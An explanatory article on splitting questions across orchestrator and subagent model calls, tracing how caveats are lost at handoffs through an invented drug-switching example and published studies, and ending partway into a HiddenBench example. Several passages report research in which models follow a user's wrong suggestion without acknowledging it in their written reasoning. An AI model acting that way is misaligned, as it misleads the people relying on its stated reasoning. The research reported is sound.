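# Splitting a task across separate model calls and passing findings between them without losing qualifications

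## How a question is divided among separate model calls

A large language model is a program that takes text as input and produces text as output. A *model call* is one run of the model on one input. The *context* of a call is all the text available to the model: the instructions, any accompanying documents, and the model's own output so far. Engineers measure context in tokens, which are usually a little shorter than a word, and every model has a maximum context length. The answer can depend only on the context and what the model learned in training.

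A developer can divide a question among several model calls when it needs more reading than one context will hold, or when its parts have little to do with one another. A *lead call*, or orchestrator, divides the question and assigns each part to a *worker*, or subagent. Each worker has an *isolated context*, which holds the material for its own part but not for the others. The worker writes a *report*, and only the report goes on to the next call. A *handoff* is the point where one call's output replaces its context. *Synthesis* is the step that combines several reports into one answer, and in many systems the lead call does it. Anthropic's guide *Building multi-agent systems* defines such a system as several model instances that run "with separate conversation contexts, coordinated through code".

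In most products, the lead and the workers are *agents*, models that use tools such as web search in a loop. Each search result enters the context before the model decides what to do next. An agent makes many model calls, but they share one growing context, so it is simplest to count the agent as a single worker.

A worker may read forty pages and pass on only forty words. Workers are used to condense material in this way, but condensing can introduce errors because the omitted text may include *qualifications*. A qualification is anything attached to a finding that limits what one may conclude from it, such as how certain it is, whom it covers, or what evidence conflicts with it.

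### The clinic and the two drugs

The following example is invented. The clinic, the drugs, the trial and all the numbers are fictitious.

A clinic asks whether it should move its patients, most of them over 75, from drug A to drug B. The lead call divides the question into relapse, side effects and cost, and writes an instruction for a separate worker on each. The relapse worker's instruction reads: "Find out whether patients relapse less often on drug B than on drug A." This instruction is sensible but leaves out the patients' age.

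The workers now search and read separately. The relapse worker finds a trial of 212 adults, all under 65, that B's maker paid for. Relapse was 18% on B and 26% on A, and the authors write that B "may" reduce relapse. Their caution is justified because, if half the participants took each drug, about 19 people relapsed on B and 28 on A, and a 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly 19 points in B's favor to 3 points against it.

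The worker reports, "Drug B cuts relapse by 8 percentage points." The other two workers send reports of about the same length, and neither gives a reason to stay with A. The lead call reads the three reports alongside the clinic's question and recommends switching to B.

| Call | What its context held | What it passed on |
|---|---|---|
| Lead call, dividing | The clinic's question, with the patients' age | Three instructions |
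| Relapse worker | One instruction; the trial (212 adults under 65, the maker's funding, 18% against 26%, "may") | "Drug B cuts relapse by 8 percentage points" |
| Side-effects worker | One instruction; studies of side effects | A short report with no objection to B |
| Cost worker | One instruction; prices | A short report with no objection to B |
| Lead call, synthesis | The clinic's question, with the patients' age; three reports | "Switch to drug B" |

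No single context held both ages, so the conclusion can be misleading even though the arithmetic is correct. The lead call's context included "over 75" and the relapse worker's included "under 65". Anyone who saw the two together would ask whether the trial applies to this clinic at all. By the time of the synthesis, the trial's size, its funding, its authors' caution and the fact that the finding rests on one trial have also been lost.

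A more careful model at the last step would not recover any of this from the text it has. A publicly funded trial of 20,000 people over 75 could have led to exactly the same sentence about 8 points, and a call that receives identical text in both cases has no basis for treating them differently. It can flag a bare number and request its source, but it can get an answer only if the system has kept the *record*, the full material that the worker saw and produced, and gives later calls a way to reach it.

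Either call could have prevented the mistake. The lead call could have included the patients' age in the instruction, which would have made the trial's age range relevant to the worker's task. Or the worker could have included the age range in its report even without that information.

### Chains, and a single context

The clinic's three workers run in parallel, receive nothing from each other, and send their reports to the same place. In a chain, each call instead starts from the previous call's output. A relapse call would pass its report to a side-effects call. That call would add its findings and pass a new text to a cost call, which would make the recommendation. UT Austin's *Sequential subagents*, a set of course slides, describes this pattern as a series of bounded jobs, each with a fresh context, and lists four things students should specify whenever they delegate: the objective,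 the output, the tools and the boundaries.

In a chain, later calls can build on earlier ones. A side-effects call that starts from "B looks better on relapse" can look for harms serious enough to cancel that advantage. A parallel worker has no basis for that search because it doesn't receive the relapse finding. But the chain adds a handoff, so the relapse finding passes through two before the recommendation, and the side-effects call may reword it on the way.

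The alternative to both is one agent that keeps everything in a single context. It reads the trial, then the studies of side effects, then the prices, and then answers. There is no handoff, so the words "under 65" are still in the context when the model writes its recommendation, though it may overlook them. But the context also fills up with material irrelevant to the current step, and a long enough task overflows it.

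When that happens, many systems use *compaction*, in which the model summarizes the older part of its context and continues from the summary. By the definition above, this is a handoff from an agent to itself, so a "single context" avoids handoffs only as long as the task fits in it.

### Anthropic's research system of June 2025

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes in unusual detail Claude's Research feature, a deployed system with parallel workers. A lead agent receives the user's question, plans an approach, and saves the plan to external memory so that it isn't lost if the context exceeds 200,000 tokens and is truncated. The lead agent then starts three to five subagents at once. Each subagent searches, assesses the results to choose its next search, and eventually returns its findings. The lead agent waits for the whole batch, combines the findings,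 and decides whether to start more subagents. Once it has enough information, it writes the answer, and a separate citation agent uses the source documents to add references.

While a batch of subagents is running, the lead agent cannot steer them and they cannot coordinate with each other, so they depend on their initial instructions. Anthropic found that short instructions worked badly. Given an instruction like "research the semiconductor shortage", one subagent investigated the 2021 car industry chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic concluded that every subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear task boundaries.

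Anthropic added example prompts to its open-source cookbook, according to Willison (2025) in *Anthropic*, a weblog post on the system. ArthurChiao (2025), in *[译] Anthropic 是如何构建 Multi-Agent Research 系统的(2025)*, reprints the English text after a Chinese translation of the original article. The lead agent's prompt tells it to classify the question first. A question about what caused the 2008 financial crisis calls for several perspectives on one issue, while a comparison of three Nordic economies splits into independent parts. A simple factual question gets one subagent, and the most complex get up to twenty. The prompt also tells the lead agent to include details in its instructions "as appropriate", such as background on the user's question and how the subagent's work contributes to the plan. In the clinic's case, these details would include the patients' age if the lead agent judged it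 appropriate.

Anthropic also anticipated a problem much like the lost "may". It instructs subagents in their prompt to watch for words like "could" and "may" in sources, and to mark speculation as speculation in their reports to the lead agent. They should flag doubtful sources and pass on conflicting information that they cannot reconcile. A worker that followed these rules would probably have kept the trial's hedge. It is less clear that it would have kept the age range, since the prompt's examples cover predictions, marketing language and unreliable websites, but not the limits of a trial's population. In the same prompt, Anthropic asks for concise, information-dense results, which could encourage subagents to omit such details. Anthropic did not publish any measurement of how often its subagents comply.

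The citation agent may add references where a source directly supports a claim, but it may not change anything else, even whitespace. According to its prompt, the system will compare the text before and after and reject any difference. This keeps the answer from being rewritten again. But in a case like the clinic's, the citation agent is the first since the relapse worker to have both the trial and a claim about it in its context, and it isn't allowed to put the "may" back. It can only leave the sentence without a reference.

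### What the 90.2% gain can and cannot show

Anthropic reports that a lead agent running Claude Opus 4, with subagents running the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal test of research questions. This appears to be a relative gain, such as a rise from 40 to 76, but Anthropic does not give either system's score. Its example is a request for all the board members of S&P 500 information technology companies. The system with subagents found them by dividing the search into separate tasks, while the single agent searched for them one after another and failed.

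In Anthropic's data, an agent typically uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many, so dividing the work uses nearly four times as many tokens as leaving it with one agent. The company's later guide gives a ratio of 3 to 10 times for equivalent tasks.

Those numbers matter because, in the same article, Anthropic found that token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance on BrowseComp, a test in which agents have to find obscure information on the web. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model brought the total to 95%. Anthropic interprets this to mean that multi-agent systems work mainly because they help spend enough tokens on the problem.

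If so, the 90.2% may have little to do with division itself. The comparison changed the number of contexts, the amount of text the system could read and write, and the models, since the single agent was all Opus and the team was mostly Sonnet. To isolate the effect of division, one would have to give a single agent of the same model the same number of tokens, and Anthropic does not describe such a run. The 80% doesn't settle the matter either, because it is a correlation from a different test. A defender of the architecture can fairly reply that a single agent with a 200,000-token limit had no good way to use fifteen chats' worth of tokens, and that separate contexts made this possible. Willison, who had been skeptical of multi-agent systems until he read the article, considered this the key benefit. The point was stronger in 2025 than it is now, because agents now run with limits of a million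 tokens.

The test also provides little evidence about whether qualifications are kept. Anthropic describes using a language model to grade research outputs on factual accuracy, citation accuracy, completeness, source quality and efficient use of tools. A strict grader might mark down "B cuts relapse by 8 points" for not matching its source, but none of these criteria specifically covers whether an answer kept the limits that its sources put on a finding. A list of board members also has very few such limits.

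### How such products are built now

By 2026 Anthropic was testing several ways to organize the work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, describes three:

- **Blocking subagents.** An orchestrator sends out subagents and waits for all of them, much as in 2025. It has no search tools of its own, so on a search task everything it learns about the outside world arrives in a report. Its own context goes through compaction at 100,000 tokens.
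- **A fixed team.** Three, five or ten agents work at the same time and exchange messages. One of them coordinates, but all of them see the full task.
- **Asynchronous subagents.** The lead agent keeps working while its subagents run. They see only the lead's instructions and never the original task, but they can message the lead and one another, and after reporting they stay idle until the lead gives them something new to do.

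These differences are substantial for the clinic. In a fixed team, the agent that read the trial would also have read that the clinic's patients are over 75. An asynchronous relapse worker would not have this information unless the lead agent included it, but it would still have the trial in its context after reporting, so the lead could send it a follow-up question about the participants' ages. Under the blocking design, each subtask gets a new subagent, so a follow-up question means starting again.

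The asynchronous design scored highest on BrowseComp, with 93.3% for Mythos 5 against 88.0% for a single agent in the table R&D World (2026) compiled, though it again used more tokens. At any given accuracy, at least one of the two non-blocking designs was faster and used fewer tokens than the blocking one. According to Anthropic, this is because a blocking orchestrator has to wait for its slowest subagent in every round, and each new subagent probably spends extra tokens getting up to date. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers only the team and the asynchronous subagents, which again work from the lead's instructions alone.

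Some research products don't divide questions this way. In *An autopsy of Claude Code's deep research*, Balić compares several products and describes OpenAI's Deep Research as one reasoning model that browses and changes course as it reads. OpenAI's *Deep Research Agents Cookbook* shows developers how to build single-agent and multi-agent pipelines. The decision to divide a question is also moving from the developer to the model. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Anthropic says that Claude Opus 5 is better at delegating to subagents without being told to.

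Balić also analyzed the research workflow in a 2026 version of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, where the division is fixed in advance. One agent splits the question into five angles, and five searchers pursue them without seeing each other's work. Other agents read the sources and extract two to five checkable claims from each, with a supporting quotation and a grade for the source's quality. Three more agents try to refute each claim, and it is dropped if at least two reject it. A final agent writes up the remaining claims. This system passes on much more than the clinic's relapse worker does, because each claim includes its quotation, so a "may" in the quoted sentence has some chance of reaching the next agent.

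Balić asked the workflow whether LoRA, a method of adapting a model that uses fewer computing resources, matches full retraining for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The run took 98 agents, 2.36 million tokens and about thirteen minutes. The readers extracted 77 claims, of which 25 went to verification and 21 passed. Seven findings reached the final text, which included the important qualification that the evidence for the largest models was thin. But the workflow runs its phases only once, so no agent looked for more evidence.

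## What is gained by answering each part in isolation

Decomposition and isolation are different, though most systems do both at once. *Decomposition* means dividing a question into subquestions. *Isolation* means keeping a piece of text out of a call's context. A model can decompose without isolating, as when it lists three subquestions about drugs A and B and answers them one after another in the same context. A developer can also isolate without decomposing, for instance by giving a finished report to a fresh call and asking it to find the errors.

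Isolation can also be partial. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes a proof-writing system in which a subagent has no access to the lead's conversation but can read any notes and files the lead attaches to its instructions.

There are two main arguments for isolating workers. One is that a misleading cue cannot affect a call that doesn't include it. The other is that a model uses relevant text better when there is less irrelevant text around it.

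### Hiding a misleading cue

Suppose the clinic's director had added to the question, "I think B is the better drug, but see what you find." The argument for keeping that sentence away from the relapse worker goes like this:

1. A misleading cue in a model's context can change its answer, often without appearing in the reasoning it writes down.
2. A call's output depends only on its context and on what the model learned in training.
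3. The worker's context does not contain the cue.
4. The call that writes the final answer relies on the workers' reports, even if it sees the cue itself.

If statements 2 and 3 hold, the director's opinion has no effect on the relapse report. Statement 1 is why this matters. The opinion could still decide the recommendation if statement 4 doesn't hold.

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tests this argument in a controlled comparison of three ways to have a model reason before it answers a multiple-choice question, such as whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore. In *chain of thought*, the model reasons step by step and then answers, all in one context. In *chain-of-thought decomposition*, it writes a subquestion ("When was the band The Shins formed?"), answers it, and goes on to the next,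 still in one context. In *factored decomposition*, one call writes the subquestions, and a separate call answers each of them without seeing the original question. The decomposing call then inserts these answers into any subquestions that depend on them. When no subquestions remain, a final call receives the original question with all the subquestions and answers, and picks a choice.

The researchers wanted to know how *faithful* the written reasoning was, meaning how well it reflected the way the model actually reached its answer. Nobody can observe that directly, so they used indirect tests:

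- Truncation: they cut the reasoning off after each step and asked for the answer. If the model already gives its final answer after a small part of the reasoning, it probably wasn't relying on the rest.
- Corruption: they had the model plant a mistake in one step, regenerated the steps after it, and asked again. A model that relies on its reasoning should often change its answer.
- Biasing cues: they added a sentence in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and measured how far accuracy fell. The written reasoning never mentioned the suggestion, so a model that followed it was not relying on its stated reasoning alone. In another version, the correct choice in every worked example in the prompt was "A".

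They ran all this on 1,200 questions from four tasks, with one model built on the same base as Claude 1.3.

| | Chain of thought | Decomposition in one context | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to truncation (higher means more reliance on the reasoning) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers that changed after a planted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
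| Accuracy lost to a wrong suggestion | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |
| Accuracy lost when every example's answer was "A" | 1.2 points | 2.8 points | None (a gain of 2.1) |

Decomposition in one context is the useful control because it has the subquestions without the isolation. It did worse than plain chain of thought when given a wrong suggestion, so the protection in the last column came from something other than listing subquestions. But for planted mistakes, the subquestion format accounts for most of the effect. The "A" examples barely affected any of the three methods, and the researchers attributed the small gain to noise.

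Radhakrishnan and colleagues told the model in the final call of factored decomposition that the subanswers were correct and that it should "defer to them on all matters". The single-context methods had no such instruction, so some of the extra reliance on the reasoning, and some of the resistance to the suggestion, may come from the instruction to defer.

Factored decomposition was less accurate partly because the model sometimes wrote subquestions that nobody could answer without more context, then repeated them and still got no answer. In other cases, the subanswers supported more than one choice. A final call that relies on its subanswers will also rely on the wrong ones. Factored decomposition was 81.8% accurate, only about two points better than showing the model worked examples and having it answer without reasoning.

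Whether this is a good trade depends on how often misleading cues occur. When the user suggests a wrong answer, subtracting the losses from the baselines gives an accuracy of about 65% for chain of thought and 73% for factored decomposition. On these numbers, factored decomposition is more accurate overall only if more than about a third of questions include a wrong suggestion. Correct suggestions would raise that threshold, because they help the method that is more influenced by suggestions.

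The idea of answering small parts separately predates these experiments. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trace it to Stuhlmüller, who in 2018 described the *factored cognition* hypothesis that one can break tasks into small, mostly independent subtasks. In the same year, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei answered questions by decomposing them and trained a model to predict the improved answers. In 2023, Reppert and colleagues had a person help divide scientific questions for a language model.

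The nearest test on a recent model gives a weaker result. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts, and had Claude Opus 4.6 review them. Seeing the conversation that produced each piece might bias the model toward approving its own work. A review in a fresh session, without that conversation, scored 28.6% on F1, a measure that combines the share of errors found with the share of findings that were real. A single review in the original session scored 27.1%, and the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.26). The fresh session clearly beat only a second review in the original session, which scored 21.7%. Song at first reported a significant advantage over the single review as well, but withdrew that claim after excluding a run whose records could not be verified.

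*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested whether giving gpt-oss-120b an arbitrary number first would sway its estimates. The number typically had no effect on general-knowledge questions, but when asked about invented quantities, the model more or less repeated it. That may be reasonable when the number is the only information available. But people mostly use research workers to find things the model doesn't know, which is where such cues have the most influence.

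Warning the model is less effective than hiding the cue, at least when the cue is a mistake. *Contextual Drag* (2026) found that errors in the context kept distorting a model's reasoning even after explicit signals that they were errors. Reasoning before answering is also only a partial remedy. It makes models less likely to go along with a user's suggestion, but it also masks the cases where they do, according to *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026).

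Models now vary a great deal in how much they ignore their own stated reasoning. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) found that fewer than 18% of the reasoning steps were necessary to the answers of general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4, compared with 74 to 88% for OpenAI's o4-mini on five of six tasks. Training can evidently make a model rely on its stated reasoning without isolating the parts of a task.

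### Removing irrelevant text

The other argument needs no misleading cue:

1. Irrelevant text in the context makes a model's answers worse.
2. A worker's context holds less irrelevant text than a single agent's would.
3. The worker's context still holds everything the worker needs.

Anthropic calls the problem "context pollution" and gives the example of a customer-support agent that has to diagnose a technical fault with 2,000 tokens of order history in its context. An older name, "context rot", comes from Chroma's *Context Rot*, which found that 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, became less reliable as their input grew.

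In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) ran the cleanest recent test. They gave five models the same 400 olympiad mathematics problems in four ways: alone, after a long passage of Shakespeare, as the second problem in a chat, and as one of two problems in a single message. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Alone | After Shakespeare | Second in a chat | Two in one message |
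|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5 | 67.8 | 67.0 | 62.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7 | 67.0 | 71.0 | 52.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8 | 64.0 | 69.3 | 64.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8 | 80.3 | 82.5 | 67.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8 | 70.8 | 72.8 | 65.0 |

Every model did best when given the problem alone, but the size of the benefit depends on the alternative. Models scored 10 to 20 points higher in isolation than when one call had to answer both problems at once. An agent that works through its subquestions in turn is more like the chat, where models scored 0.3 to 7.5 points lower than in isolation.

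When the models mentioned the Shakespeare plays, they dismissed them as irrelevant and showed no confusion, but they reasoned less. Qwen3.5-27B went from about 28,800 tokens per problem to 16,400. Rodionov and colleagues looked for the cause in an earlier Qwen model on easier problems. It reached its first candidate answer only slightly sooner than usual, and most of the shortening came afterwards, when it would normally have checked its work. When they removed the last 64 tokens of its reasoning and let it continue for another 64, it finished reasoning 46% of the time with 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text in the context, and 21% of the time with none.

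Text that resembles the question does more damage than Shakespeare. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, tested seven models on eleven datasets. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average fell from 77.8 to 70.8 with a random document in the context, and to 48.0 with a passage written to look relevant without helping. (The average is a harmonic mean, which gives the worst scores extra weight.)

Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, explain mathematically how distractors interfere. A language model gives each passage a kind of relevance score, and the decisive passage's score has a ceiling. Each added distractor is another chance for a wrong passage to score high. In their simplified mathematical model with *N* distractors, the decisive passage's margin must grow at least in proportion to √(log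 *N*) to keep accuracy at a fixed level. This growth is slow, since going from 10 distractors to 10,000 only doubles √(log *N*).

But material from a neighboring subtask may sometimes help. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how a preceding sentence changes small open models' internal support for "Berlin" as the continuation of "The capital of Germany is". "Computers are useful" lowered that support, but "The capital of France is Paris" raised it by serving as an example of the task. A worker could benefit in the same way from seeing how another worker handled a similar part.

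Longer inputs can also lower scores when all of the text matters. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models recalled a fact from 512,000 tokens almost perfectly. But on tasks where a model must follow a long series of changes or infer a pattern from many observations, some models' scores fell by up to 80% between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens. Isolation is of limited use for these tasks because they need the whole sequence.

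Two experiments with agents suggest that short contexts help less than the single-question tests imply. Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026), in *You don't need long context*, kept contexts short through frequent compaction and found that frontier models lost little or no accuracy. This is a good reason to use short contexts, since generating a token can cost 3.6 to 7 times as much with a 256,000-token window as with a 16,000-token one. But if long contexts seriously harmed accuracy, we would expect shortening them to improve it. Compaction may have hidden such an improvement by discarding useful information.

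*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) gives even less support for answering parts in isolation. Success fell as tasks grew from 2 to 32 steps. Padding the context lowered success but did not steepen the decline as tasks got longer, whereas compressing the context did. The study attributes the decline to the number of dependent steps.

*Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) compared a single search agent with a lead and isolated workers, using the same model for both arrangements, which Anthropic's 90.2% comparison did not do. The questions seem ideal for division because each asks for several unrelated facts, such as the release years of five books. The lead had no search tool and saw only the workers' final answers. Across four models, both arrangements averaged 77% on facts from before the models' training cutoffs. On newer facts, the single agent scored 75% and the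 divided system 66%, even though the workers together could make twice as many searches. One exception was the small open model Qwen3-30B, which gained from division in six of eight conditions. Four or five lookups may be too few to clutter a context badly, so the study tests the drawbacks of division better than the benefits of isolation on a long task.

### When isolation does not protect the answer

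Radhakrishnan and colleagues expected isolation to reduce bias only "so long as the subquestions do not contain the biasing features". A lead call that has read the director's opinion might write, "Find the evidence that drug B prevents relapse better than drug A." The worker never sees the director's sentence, but the request still conveys the opinion. Such wording can matter even when the data are fixed. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) found that agents analyzed identical numbers differently depending on what the numbers were supposed to describe, most clearly in a medical task.

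Another of the 2023 experiments shows how hard it is to block a cue on purpose. Users stated an opinion and then asked a related question. A model that ignored the opinion would disagree with the user half the time. The model disagreed in 4.7% of cases with chain of thought and in 14.7% with factored decomposition. Radhakrishnan and colleagues concluded that the higher rate under decomposition probably arose because the model phrased its subquestions too badly to convey the user's views. Clearer subquestions would have let the cue through. Any lead call that follows Anthropic's advice to give workers background on the user's question has the same difficulty, because it has to pass on the patients' age but withhold the director's opinion, and both are background.

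A lead call can also introduce bias. When GPT-5, acting as lead, was asked for the release year of *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez, it instructed a worker to find the release year of the Lord Huron song with the same name. The worker correctly answered 2015 for the song, which was the wrong year for the novel. For another 2026 novel, *The Calamity Club*, the lead's instructions referred to a film. The right book appeared three times in the worker's search results, but the worker still guessed 1913, and the lead adopted that answer.

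Stojanovska and colleagues found that such additions were common. When GPT-5 was forced to delegate and specified what kind of work a recent title was, it was right 6% of the time, compared with 63% when it searched for itself. A single agent can also recover from a mistaken assumption more easily, because the assumption and the search results that contradict it are in the same context.

Isolation gives even less protection when the bias lies in the choice of questions. A lead biased toward drug B could send out neutral questions about relapse and cost but none about side effects. The recommendation would then be slanted even though both reports were accurate and unbiased.

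However, removing text as a distraction may also remove a caveat. *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (2026) tested this with 47 design documents, each missing three decisions that the designers had made in conversation. A fresh reviewer that also received the conversation found about one more of the missing decisions than a reviewer without it. The conversation made little difference to finding defects visible in the document itself.

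Ghaffari and colleagues likewise found that the net benefit of filtering out distractors depends on whether the needed evidence survives the filter. This trade-off between a clean context and a complete one is worst when the parts of a question depend on each other. *When to Use Subagents* (2026) finds that subagents tend to help when subtasks are loosely linked, and that a single agent often does better when they are tightly coupled. The clinic's relapse question looks loosely linked to everything else, because nothing in it suggests that the patients' age matters. Age turns out to matter only when someone reads that the trial enrolled only people under 65, and by then the lead call has already left it out.

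## Questions whose parts cannot be judged separately

Whether the relapse trial applies to the clinic's patients depends on how their age compares with that of the trial's participants. Neither age settles the question by itself, and the comparison doesn't fit neatly under relapse, side effects or cost. On a question like this, each worker can give a correct answer with the right degree of confidence, and their combined answers can still leave the question open.

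### The connector example

*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives a very simple example. A customer orders a part that comes with one of two connector types, say round or square. One agent is given the type ordered, another is given the type that arrived, and a third call must determine whether they match. Both types are equally likely, and the type that arrives doesn't depend on the type ordered.

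If the customer ordered a round connector, the first agent's information gives a 50% probability that a round one arrived, so it reports a 50% chance of a match. It would also report 50% if the customer had ordered a square one. The second agent is in the same position.

| Ordered | Arrived | First agent's report | Second agent's report | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round | Round | 50% | 50% | Yes |
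| Round | Square | 50% | 50% | No |
| Square | Round | 50% | 50% | No |
| Square | Square | 50% | 50% | Yes |

Both reports are correct and *calibrated* (events given a 50% chance happen half the time). But they are the same in every row, so they don't help identify the real one, and the third call can still only give a 50% chance. If the agents send "round" and "square" instead, the third call can conclude with certainty that the customer got the wrong part.

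We can measure this with *logarithmic loss*, which gives a forecaster a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability they gave to what actually happened. The penalty is in nats if the logarithm is natural. A forecast of 50% has a penalty of log 2, or about 0.69 nats, whichever way things turn out, and no forecast based on the two reports does better on average. Someone who has the two facts can forecast 0% or 100%, always be right, and get no penalty. Replacing the facts with probabilities therefore adds log 2 nats to the penalty, which equals one bit, all the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds.

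Chu and Shen call this cost the *reporting loss* and define it for any such question. Let *Y* be the answer, *S* the information all agents share, *U* their private observations, and *P* the exact probabilities they report. Then

reporting loss = *H*(*Y* | *S*, *P*) − *H*(*Y* | *S*, *U*) = *I*(*Y*; *U* | *S*, *P*).

*H* is the conditional entropy, which here is the lowest average penalty anyone can achieve with the information after the bar. The first term is the best score from the reports, and the second is the best score from the observations. The difference is a conditional mutual information, *I*, which measures how much someone who already had the shared information and the reports would still learn about the answer from the private observations. The second equality holds because the reports follow from *S* and *U*, so adding them to the observations changes nothing. For the connectors,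 the first term is log 2 and the second is 0.

### When probabilities are enough

In another example, a machine is faulty with probability one half, and three agents each read a different sensor. Each sensor is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. An agent whose sensor indicates a fault reports a 70% chance of a fault, and an agent whose sensor indicates no fault reports 30%.

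One combines the reports by converting each probability to odds and multiplying. Two reports of 70% and one of 30% give 7/3 × 7/3 × 3/7 = 7/3, or 70%, the same figure someone who saw all three readings would reach. If the agents also share some evidence, the formula must divide it out so that it counts only once. The reporting loss is zero because, given the machine's true state, one reading has no bearing on how to interpret another. With the connectors, however, what "round" implies depends entirely on the other agent's fact.

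Forecasting may often be more like the sensors, plausibly because each piece of evidence about a future event usually shifts the forecast a little on its own. In *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026), forecasting agents received different pieces of evidence. Their combined forecasts were 74.1% accurate before they exchanged anything and 77.9% after they exchanged reasons. An earlier method that polls a crowd of models scored 65.9%.

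One objection to the connector example is that it relies on a coincidence. In *We Can't Disagree Forever*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) studied two people who repeatedly tell each other their probabilities and revise them. The two may settle on a different probability than if they had shared their information, but such cases are rare, and with probability 1 a single exchange is enough to reach the same result.

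Now suppose that 60% of connectors are round, among both orders and deliveries. An agent that knows its connector is round reports a 60% chance of a match, and an agent that knows its connector is square reports 40%. Anyone who knows about the 60–40 split can infer each connector's type from the reports. Reports of 60% and 40% mean that the connectors don't match, and two reports of 40% mean that both are square, so the match is certain.

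But this works only if the numbers are exact and the receiver knows how the sender arrived at them. A worker that writes "about even" in both cases loses the information that distinguishes them. Reports in ordinary prose are rarely precise enough to decode, so the coincidence is more common with language models than with the idealized people in the theorem.

### Sufficiency, selection and utilization

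Sending facts instead of probabilities doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. Chu and Shen distinguish three requirements:

- **Sufficiency:** the form of the message can carry what the joint answer needs. In this sense a *sufficient report* keeps everything in the record that the receiving call needs for its task.
- **Selection:** the sender identifies the relevant evidence and sends it.
- **Utilization:** the receiver uses what it gets correctly.

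They tested all three with small open models (Qwen3.5 at 9 and 27 billion parameters, and the smaller Gemma-4-E4B) on artificial tasks where they could calculate the ideal answer.

A fuller version of the connector problem tested sufficiency. One agent had an order's connector type, required capacity and required temperature rating, and the other had the same three details for the delivered product. When the agents sent probabilities and a formula combined them, the result was correct in 44 of 60 cases for each of the three models. When a fixed rule forwarded the specifications instead, a final call got all 60 right. Both Qwen models had reported exactly the right probabilities, so better estimates would not have helped.

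A program that always answered "incompatible" would do about as well as 44 of 60. By the task's rules, only 18 of the 64 possible combinations of order and product are compatible, so the program would be right on the other 46.

In another task, Chu and Shen varied the reporting loss from zero to log 2 nats across nine settings. For the larger Qwen model, the measured loss from sending probabilities was always within 0.02 nats of the theoretical value.

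### Asking before answering

It is hard for a sender to choose what to pass on without knowing what the receiver needs. In Chu and Shen's lookup task, one agent has a repair manual that lists, for each of 16 or 64 error codes, whether the machine needs service. The other agent knows which code the machine is showing. If only the agent with the manual can send a message, the message has to cover every possible code, so its length in bits grows in proportion to the size of the manual. If the other agent goes first, it can name one of 64 codes in six bits, and the agent with the manual can answer in one more.

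With 64 tokens for messages, a fixed rule that sent manual entries in order could send only seven. The right entry was among them in 29 of 100 cases, and the final call guessed on the rest, getting 74 right in total. When the agent with the error code sent the code first, both Qwen models got all 100 right. Chu and Shen also ran the same cases with the code visible to everyone from the start, and the one-way message also scored 100, so the benefit came from telling the manual holder what to look for.

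Asking first isn't always necessary. When Chu and Shen wrote the manual in a compact code, all 64 entries fitted into about 30 tokens, so nobody had to choose which ones to send, and a single one-way message did as well as asking.

A model can still fail to use a complete message correctly. A manual with 1,024 entries fitted into 256 tokens in the compact code, but the larger Qwen model misread it in 3 of 25 cases. It got all 25 right with the same messages when its reasoning limit was raised from about 4,000 tokens to about 32,000. Asking first also gave 25 out of 25, but took about eight times as much total computation as reading with the 4,000-token limit.

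Asking first can also fail if the question is never sent. In 32 of 50 exchanges between Gemma agents, the error code never got through, mostly because the agent that had it sent an empty message. Asking first scored 35 of 50, slightly below the 37 from a one-way message. In the 16 cases where both the code and the right entry arrived, Gemma was always correct. The smaller Qwen model also sometimes omitted the code when it had larger message budgets or was discussing the case. It made 18 errors in these exchanges, all with the code missing, and in 17 of them the final call gave its wrong answer with complete certainty.

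These problems are tidy because the facts come as labelled items, a program copies them without rewording, and the answer is yes or no. Larger models would probably omit the question less often, and the 3 errors came from a sample of only 25. But the sufficiency result doesn't depend on the model, because no receiver can recover what the reports leave out.

### Hidden profiles

The nearest test in ordinary language is HiddenBench, a set of 65 group decisions that Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built to see whether agents can pool what they know. In one of them, four agents have to evacuate a village to West City, East Town or North Hill. All four know that West City has well-stocked hotels and lies across a bridge, that East Town offers shelter and volunteers and lies beyond a tunnel, and that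 North Hill has only a school without much privacy, with a mudslide across its walking trails. Each agent also has one fact of its own:

- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A massive fire has blocked the supply truck.

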